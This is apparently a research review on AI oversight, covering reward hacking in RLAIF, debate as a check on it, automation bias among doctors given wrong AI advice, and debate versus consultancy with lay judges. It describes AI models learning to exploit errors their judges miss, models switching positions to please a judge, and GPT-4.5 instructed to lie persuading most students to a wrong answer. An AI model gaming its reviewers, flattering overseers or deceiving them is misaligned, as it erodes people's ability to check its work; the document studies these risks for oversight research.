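Training the AI can erode an expert's advantage over a novice even when the expert has plenty of time. Suppose half of an AI's programs are correct at the start. Of the wrong ones, 90% contain ordinary mistakes and 10% misuse an obscure library. An expert catches 90% of the ordinary mistakes and 30% of the library mistakes, while a novice catches 40% and 20%, respectively. Both approve every correct program. In each round of training, the AI learns to produce programs in the same proportions as those the reviewer approved.

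| Reviewer used in training | Catch rate at the start | After one round | After two rounds | Programs still wrong after two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 38% | 37% | 37% | 28% |
| Expert | 84% | 64% | 39% | 5% |

Training with the expert produces a much better AI, but after two rounds about 85% of its remaining errors are library mistakes, and the expert's overall catch rate has fallen to 39%. A novice checking the same AI would catch about 23% of its errors, so the expert's lead over the novice has shrunk from 46 percentage points to 16. Training with the novice leaves mostly ordinary mistakes, and an expert who had taken no part in that training would still catch 80% of them. An AI therefore learns which errors its particular judges miss, which is one reason to use more than one kind of judge. The expert's benefit also depends on whether the AI can produce more right answers.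 The models that Wen and colleagues trained barely improved, so nearly all the gain in approval came from errors that reviewers missed.

A critic that points out errors might slow this process. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. In the baseline, standard reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), the judge read only the proposed solution. Its approval kept rising as training continued, but its verdicts became less accurate, and eventually the solutions did too. In the debate version, the model being trained also played a critic, rewarded for persuading the judge that the solution was wrong. The judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer in this version.

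Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without it. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. Kenton and colleagues think it matters more that accuracy stayed high after the peak, since developers without an answer key would not know when to stop training.

They also weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. The judge still had whatever mathematics it had learned, but less room to work through a problem. The model in training learned to exploit this weaker judge faster. Adding a rebuttal to the debate recovered most of the lost accuracy in solutions. This is closer to a test of time pressure than any of the human studies above, though limiting a model's reasoning may not have the same effect as giving a person a deadline.

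The judge in these debates was an AI model similar to the debaters, and human judges may have different weaknesses. In early trials without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time. Limits of up to 150 words stopped this but left the critic little space to explain a subtle error. Human novices might need such limits more than experts do, since in Wood and colleagues' research on persuasion, the people swayed by longer messages were the least knowledgeable.

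## Doctors given wrong advice by AI

Few of the code-review studies could show whether experience makes people better at resisting a wrong AI. Medical researchers have tested this more directly by giving the same deliberately wrong advice to clinicians with different amounts of experience. They call the tendency to favour an automated system's suggestions *automation bias*. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes one way to measure it, which is to count how often people abandon a correct judgement for a wrong suggestion. This is equivalent to the harmful switch rate. The paper also notes that earlier research had not settled whether inexperience makes the bias worse.

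The less experienced people in these experiments are mostly trainees or doctors from another speciality. They know far more medicine than a true novice, so the experiments compare different levels of expertise.

### Wrong categories on mammograms

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions that appeared to come from an AI system. The radiologists assigned each mammogram a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. The suggested category was right for the first ten mammograms, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

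| Experience | Radiologists | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong | Estimated harmful switch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% | 75% |
| Moderate | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% | 69% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% | 45% |

The trade publication Diagnostic Imaging reports that the radiologists never read the mammograms without the AI, so the last column is a rough estimate. It assumes that each group, working alone, would have been as accurate on the 12 mammograms with misleading suggestions as it was on those with correct ones. If correct suggestions raised accuracy, the true rates are lower. For example, if every group would have scored 65% alone, the rates would be 70%, 62% and 30%.

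More experienced radiologists were misled less often, but even the very experienced group, who averaged more than 15 years of experience according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were especially likely to follow the AI when it suggested too high a category, possibly because junior doctors find it hard to dismiss a warning that something is wrong.

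When the AI's suggestions were right, all three groups scored about 80%, so the experienced radiologists' resistance to wrong suggestions did not visibly reduce their accuracy here. The helpful switch rate can't be calculated from these scores, because nobody knows how many of those mammograms each group would have got right alone.

Incorrect AI advice can also mislead experts by changing where they look. *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* (AuntMinnie, 2026) describes a study in which radiologists' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they caught, fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly indicated that nothing was there. Eye tracking showed that they looked at the cancers less often and for less time. Doctors can make little use of their knowledge when they have barely looked at a lesion. The study covered only specialists.

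### The same diagnosis for specialists and non-specialists

Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, compared 138 radiologists with 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each participant diagnosed eight cases with written advice that was accurate for six and inaccurate for two. Human experts had prepared all the advice, but the researchers told some participants it came from an AI and others that it came from an experienced radiologist. The advice gave a diagnosis and a list of findings. When the advice was inaccurate, the findings were plausible and supported the wrong diagnosis, which makes this advice closer to an argument than a mammogram category is.

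Of the radiologists, 28% rejected both wrong diagnoses and 28% accepted both. Of the non-specialists, 17% rejected both and 42% accepted both. The rest of each group accepted one, so radiologists rejected about 50% of the wrong diagnoses and non-specialists about 38%. The researchers counted any disagreement with a wrong diagnosis as correct, so these rates measure how often doctors rejected wrong advice, not how often they made the right diagnosis.

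The radiologists also accepted accurate advice more often. Gaube and colleagues report that accurate advice improved performance by about 40% among radiologists and 38% among non-specialists. If these are percentage points, as their statistical model suggests, radiologists accepted about 90% of the accurate diagnoses and non-specialists about 75%. The radiologists were therefore better at telling good advice from bad, not simply more resistant to all advice, as we would expect if knowledge helps people weigh arguments. However, participants saw the advice together with the X-ray and gave no diagnosis beforehand, so neither switch rate can be calculated. A radiologist who accepted a correct diagnosis may have been about to make it anyway.

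Radiologists rated the advice worse when they thought it came from an AI, but they followed it just as often. The scepticism doctors express is therefore a poor guide to who will resist the advice. Within each group, neither years of practice nor any other trait the researchers measured predicted which doctors the wrong advice would mislead, although radiologists with more years of practice were more accurate overall.

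The non-specialists' openness to AI helps them when the AI is right. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, a follow-up that used only correct advice, non-specialists were more accurate when the advice was labeled as coming from AI.

### Who gains from good advice

Other experiments recorded what doctors thought before or without the AI, which makes it easier to see how its advice changed their minds. In *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues, 2020), 302 people, most of them dermatologists or dermatology trainees, chose among seven diagnoses for images of skin lesions, first alone and then with support. When the support was the AI's probability for each diagnosis, accuracy rose from 63.6% to 77.0%.

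The least experienced participants gained the most. They changed 26.0% of their diagnoses, compared with 14.7% for the experts. Experts gained about 13 points when they were unsure of their first answer, but nothing when they were confident. When the AI's preferred diagnosis contradicted theirs, experts changed their answer 54% of the time if unsure and 30% if confident. The least experienced tended to change theirs even when they were confident. The researchers measured confidence only indirectly, by how quickly people answered.

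In a second round with 155 participants, the researchers altered some of the AI's probabilities to favour a random wrong diagnosis. The median gain of 9.5 points became a median loss of 6.3, and people at every level of experience did worse. The article does not give a figure for each level or separate the changes by whether the person or the AI had been right, so switch rates cannot be calculated from it. A random diagnosis is also often implausible, so this is a milder test than an error chosen to be convincing.

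Later reviews confirm that less experienced doctors gain more from AI support with skin lesions. *Human-AI interaction in skin cancer diagnosis* (2024) pooled 12 studies and found the smallest improvement among dermatologists. *How is Artificial Intelligence Transforming the Skin Cancer Screening Pathway?* (2026) reports that AI raised generalists' sensitivity from 64.6% to 92.5%, but expert dermatologists' only from 84.2% to 86.3%. The generalists therefore caught about 79% of the cancers they would otherwise have missed, and the experts caught 13%. The generalists also raised more false alarms, as their specificity (the share of harmless lesions they correctly identified) fell by 6.3 points, while the experts' specificity held steady or improved.

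Those recovery figures resemble helpful switch rates, but they may overstate how much harder experts are to correct. The cancers that a dermatologist misses are probably difficult ones, which the AI may have missed too.

### Brain scans read with and without AI

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine radiologists read the same 20 brain scans twice, once with AI and once without, at least four weeks apart. In half the scans, the AI had marked at least one normal blood vessel as an aneurysm. Three of the readers were trainees with a year or less of experience in neuroradiology, three were qualified radiologists, and three were qualified neuroradiologists.

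| | Trainees | Radiologists | Neuroradiologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aneurysms found without AI | 69% | 97% | 94% |
| Aneurysms found with AI | 100% | 97% | 97% |
| False alarms confidently ruled out without AI, of 30 | 19 | 18 | 19 |
| False alarms confidently ruled out with AI, of 30 | 7 | 14 | 19 |

Without the AI, trainees and neuroradiologists were equally likely to be certain that the normal vessels were normal. When the AI gave false alarms, the trainees lost most of their certainty, while the neuroradiologists' certainty was unchanged overall. Because the two groups were equally certain without the AI, the difference came from how they responded to it. But each group had only three readers, so one unusually suggestible trainee could account for much of the difference.

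Losing certainty is milder than switching to the wrong answer, since a trainee might have moved only from "certainly not present" to "likely not present". But it still had consequences, as trainees recommended 21 follow-up MRI scans for the same false alarms with the AI and 9 without it. Neuroradiologists recommended 6 with it and 8 without it.

The trainees also benefited most, finding every aneurysm with the AI's help. The neuroradiologists had missed only about two of their 36 chances to find an aneurysm, so the experiment could not show whether they would reject a correction when they were wrong.

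A doctor can also act on AI advice without believing it. Two of the radiologists said they would feel compelled to follow up an AI finding for legal reasons even if they doubted it. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) reports a similar result for breast imaging trainees who were given wrong risk estimates from a language model. In 19.4% of the cases where trainees had chosen the right BI-RADS category, they still changed the patient's management to fit the wrong estimate. A study that recorded only their opinion of the image would have counted them as resisting the AI.

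### When the advice comes with reasons

Most of this advice was a label, a mark or a set of probabilities. A language model can also supply several paragraphs explaining why its answer is right. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, says it is plausible that fluent and confident language makes automation bias worse, but it found no studies that had tested this directly.

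Qazi and colleagues (2025) showed in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* that doctors trained in AI can still be misled by it. They recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half the physicians, the researchers had deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. About 70% of each group consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician, a medical news service.

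Physicians who received error-free AI recommendations scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those who received flawed ones. The first group's top diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases, and the second group's in 76.1%. If the errors did harm only in the three cases that contained them, accuracy on those cases was about 29 percentage points lower, or 37 after the researchers' statistical adjustments.

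That difference is larger than the harm from wrong advice alone, because the comparison group received correct advice. The trial had no group of physicians working unaided, so it cannot separate the harm of wrong advice from the benefit of correct advice. It also does not show that AI training is useless, since all the physicians had taken the course. The trial treated them as one group and did not compare them by seniority.

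Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, came closest to comparing advice alone with advice supported by an argument. They asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 published cases, randomly assigning them to work alone or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output. The AI's errors were its own, not ones that someone had designed to deceive.

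| Format of the advice | AI's accuracy | Radiologists agreed when the AI was right | Radiologists agreed when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, little or no explanation | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Five ranked diagnoses, each with a short justification | 65% | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 91–94% | 30% |

The ranges cover cases with correct and incorrect explanations. Radiologists were not noticeably more likely to accept a wrong diagnosis when the AI gave step-by-step reasoning than when it gave a nearly bare answer. They did much worse with the ranked list, perhaps because five options seem to cover every possibility. These figures include cases in which the radiologist would have reached the AI's diagnosis alone. The formats are also not perfectly comparable, because the AI was wrong on different cases in each.

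Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12 points more accurate than those who worked alone, and 7 points more accurate than those who saw the nearly bare answer. Spitzer and colleagues think the reasoning helped radiologists notice when the AI was wrong. But this fits poorly with their finding that radiologists accepted correct diagnoses with flawed reasoning 94% of the time, slightly more often than when the reasoning was sound. The radiologists either already knew the answer or were not checking the reasoning closely. Step-by-step reasoning also had no significant advantage in cases where the AI's advice was equally right or wrong in all three formats.

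Overall, radiologists with more than 12 years of experience benefited about as much as those with less. But the researchers did not report how often each group accepted wrong diagnoses, so their results don't show whether experience protects against a bad argument.

*AI Consilium* (2026) cites a study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which a language model's explanations made physicians more likely to agree with its diagnoses, even though the explanations contained substantial errors.

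### Citations that seem to support a wrong answer

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) has enough data to calculate both switch rates. Forty-six physicians who treat skin conditions each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. They then saw the answer chosen by CORA, a system built on a language model, and the passages it cited from guidelines and a textbook. They rated whether each passage supported CORA's answer and could then change their own.

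The helpful switch rate was 64% and the harmful switch rate was 35%. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, but according to the published counts, all of the improvement came from the questions CORA got right.

| | CORA right (644 decisions) | CORA wrong (92 decisions) |
|---|---|---|
| Physician correct before seeing CORA | 73% | 52% |
| Physician correct afterwards | 90% | 34% |

The physicians initially gave fewer right answers on the questions that CORA got wrong, which suggests that people and AI find some of the same questions hard. Physicians with CORA were still less accurate than CORA alone, which was right in 87.5% of decisions.

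Physicians gave up their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases when they thought at least one cited passage supported a wrong answer, but in only 2 of 25 when they thought none did. Their judgement of the passages was also useful when CORA was right, since they accepted 77% of the corrections they thought a passage supported and 34% of the others.

These physicians examined the evidence instead of deferring to the AI, but a passage about the right disease could seem to prove a conclusion it did not establish. Quotations were less dangerous in the hidden-text debates because an opponent could quote the passage that supported the opposite conclusion.

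The numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not control which passages seemed supportive. The physicians also rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so some may have found the answer convincing first and then read the passages generously. If so, the figures overstate how much the citations persuaded them.

### How much protection experience gives

In direct comparisons of doctors given wrong advice, the more experienced consistently did better, but the size of their advantage varied. In the study by Gaube and colleagues, radiologists accepted about a fifth fewer wrong diagnoses than non-specialists did. Among the mammogram readers, the most experienced had an estimated harmful switch rate two-fifths to three-fifths lower than that of the least experienced. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), wrong AI predictions cut accuracy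 by 10 points among 191 physicians and by 18 points among 66 advanced practice providers, who have shorter medical training. The study did not test that difference for statistical significance.

How much good advice experts reject is harder to establish. Radiologists reading chest X-rays accepted more correct diagnoses than non-specialists did, while dermatologists using AI corrected far fewer of the cancers they had missed than generalists did. Both results can be true because experts will often agree with a correct AI when they already had the same answer in mind, but may still resist its advice in the rarer cases where they are wrong. To measure that resistance, researchers would have to give experts and less experienced doctors correct advice on cases that both had got wrong.

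AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* (2026) describes a study of how clinicians work with language models. The researchers thought expertise could protect clinicians from bad reasoning but could also anchor them to their own first impression.

Most of these experiments were artificial. Doctors judged images or written cases without a patient present. The AI was also wrong far more often than a hospital would tolerate, erring on 30% of the main set of mammograms, a quarter of the chest X-rays and half of the cases given to the misled group in Pakistan. Such frequent errors might make doctors more suspicious of the AI than they would be at work.

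*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that doctors at work would learn to distrust a faulty system by seeing how their patients fare. An AI wrongly classified some simulated patients as highly sensitive to a drug. Most physicians gave those patients more doses, and then judged the drug to be more effective for them. Physicians' attitudes to AI and their views of its reliability made no difference.

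The biggest gap in the evidence is on how doctors with different levels of experience respond to written arguments. The clearest comparisons by experience used categories, marks or short lists of findings, while the trials with language models mostly studied doctors as a single group. *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* (2026) did compare 42 intermediate and senior orthopaedic doctors. It found no significant difference in how much they benefited from a language model (p = 0.10), but it was too small to rule out a difference and included no junior doctors. A senior doctor may find the flaw in an argument that a junior would accept, or may be reassured by the familiar medicine in it.

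No study appears to have given doctors and lay people the same incorrect medical reasoning. The freelancers who researched surgery questions grew more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers as they worked, but nobody gave those answers to surgeons.

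## Judges who start with the wrong belief

A doctor who rejects a wrong AI diagnosis may know enough to see the mistake, or may already have settled on a different diagnosis. Medical experiments rarely separate these two explanations, because doctors who know more usually also hold firmer views. Two research teams have separated belief from knowledge by recruiting novices and grouping them by whether their initial belief was true or false. Neither team tested domain experts, so the results are direct evidence only about novices. They are still relevant to the claim that novices are fairer judges because they have no position to defend, since many novices do have one.

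### Strong views about COVID-19

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, studied judges with strong views about COVID-19 and climate change. For the COVID-19 part, they surveyed 650 people in the United States and picked 68, half with mainstream views and half sceptical. The sceptics believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks did not work. Each judge assessed several claims, such as whether hydroxychloroquine consistently improves the outlook for hospital patients. Judges gave a verdict and a confidence rating before and after three rounds of argument with either one copy of GPT-4o, called a consultant, or two copies on opposing sides. Each consultant argued a randomly assigned side. The AIs could cite both reliable sources and misinformation.

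Judges were right about 70% of the time after a debate, roughly ten percentage points more often than after consultancy. The advantage of debate was 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 points for sceptics. These figures and the researchers' odds ratios imply approximately the following accuracy for each group.

| Judges | After consultancy | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 56% | 71% |
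| Sceptical | 64% | 69% |

The sceptics did no worse than the mainstream judges, and after consultancy they were more accurate, though that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.11). A false belief about vaccines apparently has little bearing on many other claims, such as whether men develop more antibodies than women. The researchers tried to match claims to the survey's topics, but being a sceptic was still only a rough proxy for being wrong about the claim being judged. Debate appeared to help mainstream judges more than sceptics, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.13).

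The choice of judges also weakens the comparison between debate and consultancy. After the consultancy sessions, the researchers chose 51 of the 68 judges for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges were therefore more practised and probably more careful. Their confidence before hearing the AIs matched their accuracy no better than it had in the consultancy sessions, which suggests that they did not know more about the claims. But careful reasoning might help judges only once they have arguments to weigh.

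Judges' confidence matched their accuracy better after a debate and worse after consultancy, in which a single AI advises them. The researchers measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a judge's stated confidence and the outcome. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The score fell from 0.272 to 0.231 with debate and rose from 0.266 to 0.335 with consultancy. Before hearing an AI, the judges would have scored better by stating 50% every time, and only debate brought their score below 0.25.

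An opponent may have helped judges by bringing out contrary facts. In transcript ratings by two language models, debaters presented conflicting evidence on about 67% of claims, compared with 43% to 56% for consultants. Emotional appeals were rare in both formats.

Rahman and colleagues also used AI judges. Those given personas based on the human participants' backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5% of the time after debates, compared with 69.8% for the same kind of judge without a persona. Adopting a person's beliefs, including a sceptic's, evidently did not stop these models from weighing the arguments.

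### Weak views about little-known science

Carro and colleagues chose subjects on which people would have weaker beliefs. Their 507 participants, recruited online, were not experts on the ten scientific and technological topics, which included exoplanets, quantum computers and "mirror" molecules that reverse the structure of natural ones. Each participant first chose between two general statements, for instance that scientists have or have not confirmed that planets orbit other stars. About half chose the false statement.

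Participants then answered a specific question on the same topic, such as whether the James Webb Space Telescope had found a planet of this kind. The researchers wrote the wrong answer to fit the false general statement, but only 67% of people's specific answers matched their general belief. Average confidence in the specific answers was under 60 on a 0–100 scale in most groups, so these were mostly weak views. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the arguments in three turns of up to 100 words each and was not told what the judge believed. Each participant judged only one question, unlike the judges in the COVID-19 study.

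Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028) among the 92 people in the main debate condition, but not among those who questioned a consultant. This contrast is less secure than it looks, because the debate group happened to start well below 50%. People who are guessing will tend to score closer to 50% when they answer again, whatever they read in between. By a rough calculation, the debate group's final accuracy was not clearly above chance or above the consultancy group's.

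The other conditions provide stronger evidence of a benefit. In them, another 232 people read a debate and answered again before discussing it with anyone. Across these people and the original 92, accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%. Fifty-eight of the 324 people switched from a wrong answer to the right one and 25 switched the other way, a difference that chance would rarely produce. The benefit therefore seems real, but the average gain was closer to 10 points than to 16.

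### How many judges were corrected and how many led astray

The number of judges who changed their specific answer can be calculated from the published percentages, separately for those whose general belief was true and those whose belief was false.

| Format and general belief | Began right, ended wrong | Began wrong, ended right | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy, true belief | 11 of 29 | 10 of 19 | 60%, then 58% |
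| Consultancy, false belief | 7 of 12 | 6 of 20 | 38%, then 34% |
| Main debate condition, true belief | 2 of 29 | 6 of 18 | 62%, then 70% |
| Main debate condition, false belief | 2 of 9 | 13 of 36 | 20%, then 44% |
| All who read a debate, true belief | 14 of 117 | 24 of 64 | 65%, then 70% |
| All who read a debate, false belief | 11 of 40 | 34 of 103 | 28%, then 44% |

These figures differ slightly from the harmful and helpful switch rates defined earlier, because debaters argued for both answers and the consultancy figures mix honest and dishonest advisers. Across all the debates, judges with a false general belief improved by 16 points, compared with 5.5 points for the others. They improved more because they had more wrong answers to correct, and debate corrected about a third of the wrong answers in both groups.

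Debate led 28% of judges with a false general belief away from a right answer, compared with 12% of judges whose general belief was true. Someone who doubts that exoplanets exist but guesses correctly about the telescope holds two views that fit poorly together. A debater who argues from the false belief gives that person a reason to abandon the right answer.

After consultancy, people were about 20 percentage points more likely to switch to the other answer when it suited their general belief than when it did not, but they were no more likely to switch to a true answer than to a false one. This pattern resembles biased assimilation, the tendency to rate welcome evidence more highly. Among everyone who read a debate, people were about 10 points more likely to switch when the other answer suited their general belief, and about 15 points more likely when it was true. All these figures were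 calculated after the fact, and the consultancy figures come from only 80 people.

After debate, the gap in accuracy between the two groups shrank from 37 points to 26, but judges with a false general belief still scored below 50%. Carro and colleagues found no statistically significant change within either group after correcting for the number of tests.

Judges who started with a false belief became more confident, even though most of them ended up wrong. After consultancy, their confidence rose from 57 to 74 out of 100, but only 34% were right. In the main debate condition, the confidence of similar judges rose from 61 to 70, and 44% were right. High confidence was a better guide to accuracy across all judges. Among those who had read a debate and reported confidence of at least 85, about 75% were right, a lower share than among the confident judges in Khan and colleagues' hidden-text debates.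 These high-confidence judgements made up only 28% of the judgements.

A separate group of 89 people read a debate on one question and then answered a different question on the same topic. If the debate had corrected their general belief, they should have done better on the second question too. They got 58.4% right, close to the 57.6% scored by people who answered the debated question. Among those with a false general belief, accuracy was 48%, compared with 31% on the earlier question. The researchers take this as a sign that corrections carry over, but the result was not significantly better than chance. The design also made some carry-over likely, because every debater had to argue from the general statement as well as for the specific answer, so a judge reading about the telescope would also have read the case for exoplanets in general.

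### Votes and discussions

To test whether several judges do better than one, Carro and colleagues combined the answers of people who had read the same debate, forming 72 groups of three whose members never met. Majority votes were right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. When the researchers gave more weight to confident judges, accuracy was 45.8% before the debate and 65.3% after it, the highest figure for human judges in the study.

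Weighting votes by confidence added very little. It produced the right answer in 47 of the 72 groups, compared with 45 for a simple majority, and both methods improved by 14 groups after the debate. The make-up of the group mattered far more. After the debate, weighted votes were right 86% of the time in groups where most members held a true general belief, but only 44% of the time where most held a false one. Voting can cancel out errors that people make separately, but members who shared a false belief tended to make the same error.

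Discussion did not help judges either. In one experiment, 127 people read a debate and then entered chat rooms in groups of two to four, with a neutral coordinator, for three to ten minutes. Six people switched to the right answer and seven to the wrong one, so accuracy fell slightly, from 63.0% to 62.2%, while average confidence rose from 66 to 71. In another experiment, each person talked to two language models that argued for opposite answers. Accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could be chance, and confidence rose by five points.

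Discussion may help panels of AI judges more when the judges differ from one another. Carro and colleagues assigned true beliefs to some AI judges and false ones to others, then had them discuss in panels of seven. Discussion slightly lowered accuracy in panels made up of copies of one model, from 50.9% to 48.1%, but raised it from 58.3% to 64.3% in panels drawn from several models. In the single-model panels, judges in the minority gave in more often when they were right than when they were wrong, while in the mixed panels the reverse was true. The mixed panels also had varied demographic personas, so the mix of models may not explain the whole difference. Human groups might behave differently, since people vary more than copies of a model do.

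### No view, a weak wrong view and a strong wrong view

Novices differ in whether they start with a wrong belief and how strongly they hold it. The judges in the hidden-text debates mostly had no view. The people who doubted exoplanets had a weak wrong view. A committed vaccine sceptic has a strong wrong view about vaccines. Someone who hires overseers for their lack of expertise could get any of these three kinds of novice.

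Judges with no view reached 84% to 88% accuracy after the best debates, compared with 44% for judges with a false general belief about science. The lack of a view cannot explain the whole difference, because the hidden-text judges also had verified quotations that settled many of the questions. Within the science experiment, where everyone heard the same kind of argument, judges with a weak wrong view were not noticeably less likely to correct an error. This is modest evidence against choosing novices simply because they are uncommitted.

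Strong wrong beliefs have been tested least in people. The COVID-19 sceptics held strong opinions about the pandemic, but the researchers did not select them for being wrong about each claim. The closest test of judges who were firmly wrong about the question being debated used AI models. When Carro and colleagues instructed models to hold a false general belief, the models gave the matching specific answer more reliably than people did. Among models given a false belief, debate then lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy from 17% to 6% but raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 4% to 20%. The researchers told the judges to answer from the assigned perspective, but also to revise it if they heard good enough reasons. Some models may have just kept playing the part, so these results are a poor guide to what a stubborn person would do.

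A real expert fits none of the three descriptions, because an expert's views are strong but mostly right. On most questions, an expert resembles a judge with a true general belief, but is better informed and more certain. When wrong, an expert most resembles a judge with a strong wrong view, but has more knowledge to defend it with. That knowledge might also help the expert recognise a sound correction.

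The results for novices at least show how hard it would be for debate to improve an expert's accuracy. Suppose a judge starts right on a share *p* of questions, and debate leads the judge away from a share *a* of the right answers and corrects a share *c* of the wrong ones. Debate raises accuracy only if (1 − *p*)*c* is greater than *pa*. Across all 324 people who read a debate, *a* was about 16% and *c* about 35%. At those rates, debate helps judges who start below about 69% accuracy and harms those who start above it, so an expert who started at 90% would fall to 79%.

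Experts presumably give up right answers less often than these novices did, just as the experienced doctors usually gave them up less often when the AI was wrong. But someone who starts 90% right has nine right answers for every wrong one, so debate helps only if they correct wrong answers at more than nine times the rate at which they abandon right ones. For the novices, the first rate was about twice the second. Although debate helped the novices, their results therefore do not show that it would make a good expert more accurate. Kenton and colleagues saw a similar loss when model judges with some knowledge of their own became less accurate after a debate.

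Testing experts would also require better questions. Domain specialists did not check the statements in the science study, and a few depend on definitions. The general statement about bioprinting that the researchers counted as true is that 3D printing has enabled people to make human organs. Its truth depends on what counts as an organ, so a tissue engineer might choose the "false" statement for good reasons and be marked wrong.

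### When the AI knows what the judge believes

In both studies, the AIs did not know the beliefs of the human judges they argued with. An AI that knew them might choose its position to please the judge. Some of the same researchers had tested this in an earlier experiment, *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025). They gave four language models 145 moral and other subjective questions and recorded the models' own answers. They then described a judge whose outlook conflicted with the model's answer, and asked the model to choose which side to defend. For one question, for example, the judge was vindictive and favoured vigilante justice.

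The models often switched to the side that suited the judge, but they rarely switched when they received no description of the judge. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash switched more in consultancy, where nobody would argue back, while the two OpenAI models switched more in debate. All four were more persuasive when they defended their original answer, so trying to please the judge was not necessarily a good way to win. The experiment could not settle this, because the AI judge did not adopt the outlook the researchers had described. It also involved no human judges, and its questions had no right answers against which to measure accuracy.

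If the same tendency appears on factual questions, it would matter most in open consultancy, where the AI chooses its answer. The AI could give an overseer better arguments for a wrong belief they already hold and make them more certain of it, much as GPT-4's wrong answers did to the fact-checkers. Experts' opinions are often on record, which makes it easy for an AI to agree with them. Agreement does little harm when the expert is right, but when the expert is wrong, the AI would fail to point out the mistake. A judge with no view gives the AI nothing to agree with, and this is a better reason to use uncommitted overseers than anything in how they respond to debates.

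Assigning the two sides of a debate stops an AI from choosing its position, but it can still tailor its arguments to the judge. Rahman and colleagues tested the effect of such tailoring with their persona-based AI judges, which were right 78.5% of the time when the debaters knew the judges' personas and 77.3% when they did not.

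## Lay judges facing AI that argues for false answers

Removing an AI's opponent may increase its persuasiveness much more than giving it information about its judge's beliefs. Jones and colleagues measured how often a single AI adviser could talk people out of a right answer, and whether people stopped listening to it after it had been wrong several times in a row. They ran four experiments and preregistered the main tests in each. The judges were psychology students and adults recruited online, so the evidence covers only lay people, apart from one comparison based on self-rated expertise.

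### One minute with a persuasive adviser

In the first experiment, 123 students answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence in each answer from 0% to 100%. One question asked whether the water level in a swimming pool rises or falls when someone in a canoe moves a rock from the canoe into the pool. It falls. The researchers had picked questions that people find difficult, and the students got 49% right, about what they would get by guessing.

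Each student then discussed five of the questions with GPT-4.5, which was told to defend an assigned answer and allowed to lie. The students knew only that they were talking to "an advisor" who might not always be correct. Conversations lasted 1.2 minutes on average. After each one, the student answered the question again and learned the right answer.

In the first four conversations, which established its track record, the adviser argued for the right answer four times, twice or never, depending on the group. In the fifth, which was the test, it always opposed the student's own answer. Even an adviser with a perfect record therefore argued for a false answer with about half of its students.

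The researchers chose a test question the student had been especially unsure about, to make any effect of persuasion as large as possible. But unsure people might switch answers without being persuaded, so the researchers compared the results with a chance baseline of (1 − *c*)/2, where *c* is the student's starting confidence from 0 to 1. The expected rate of switching by chance therefore ranges from 50% for a student with no confidence to 0% for one who is certain. Starting confidence averaged 21%, which put the baseline at about 40%.

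The adviser persuaded 95% of students after four right answers, 80% after two and 61% after none. When an adviser with a perfect record argued for a false answer, it persuaded 23 of 24 students (96%). Even the adviser that had just been wrong four times, with each error confirmed, did significantly better than chance. The students' confidence on the test question rose from 21% to 76%, while their accuracy fell from 51% to 47%.

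### Feedback on the adviser's record

The second experiment repeated the first with 128 other students, who never learned the right answers. This time the adviser's record made no difference. The adviser persuaded 90% of students after giving four right answers, 88% after two and 89% after none.

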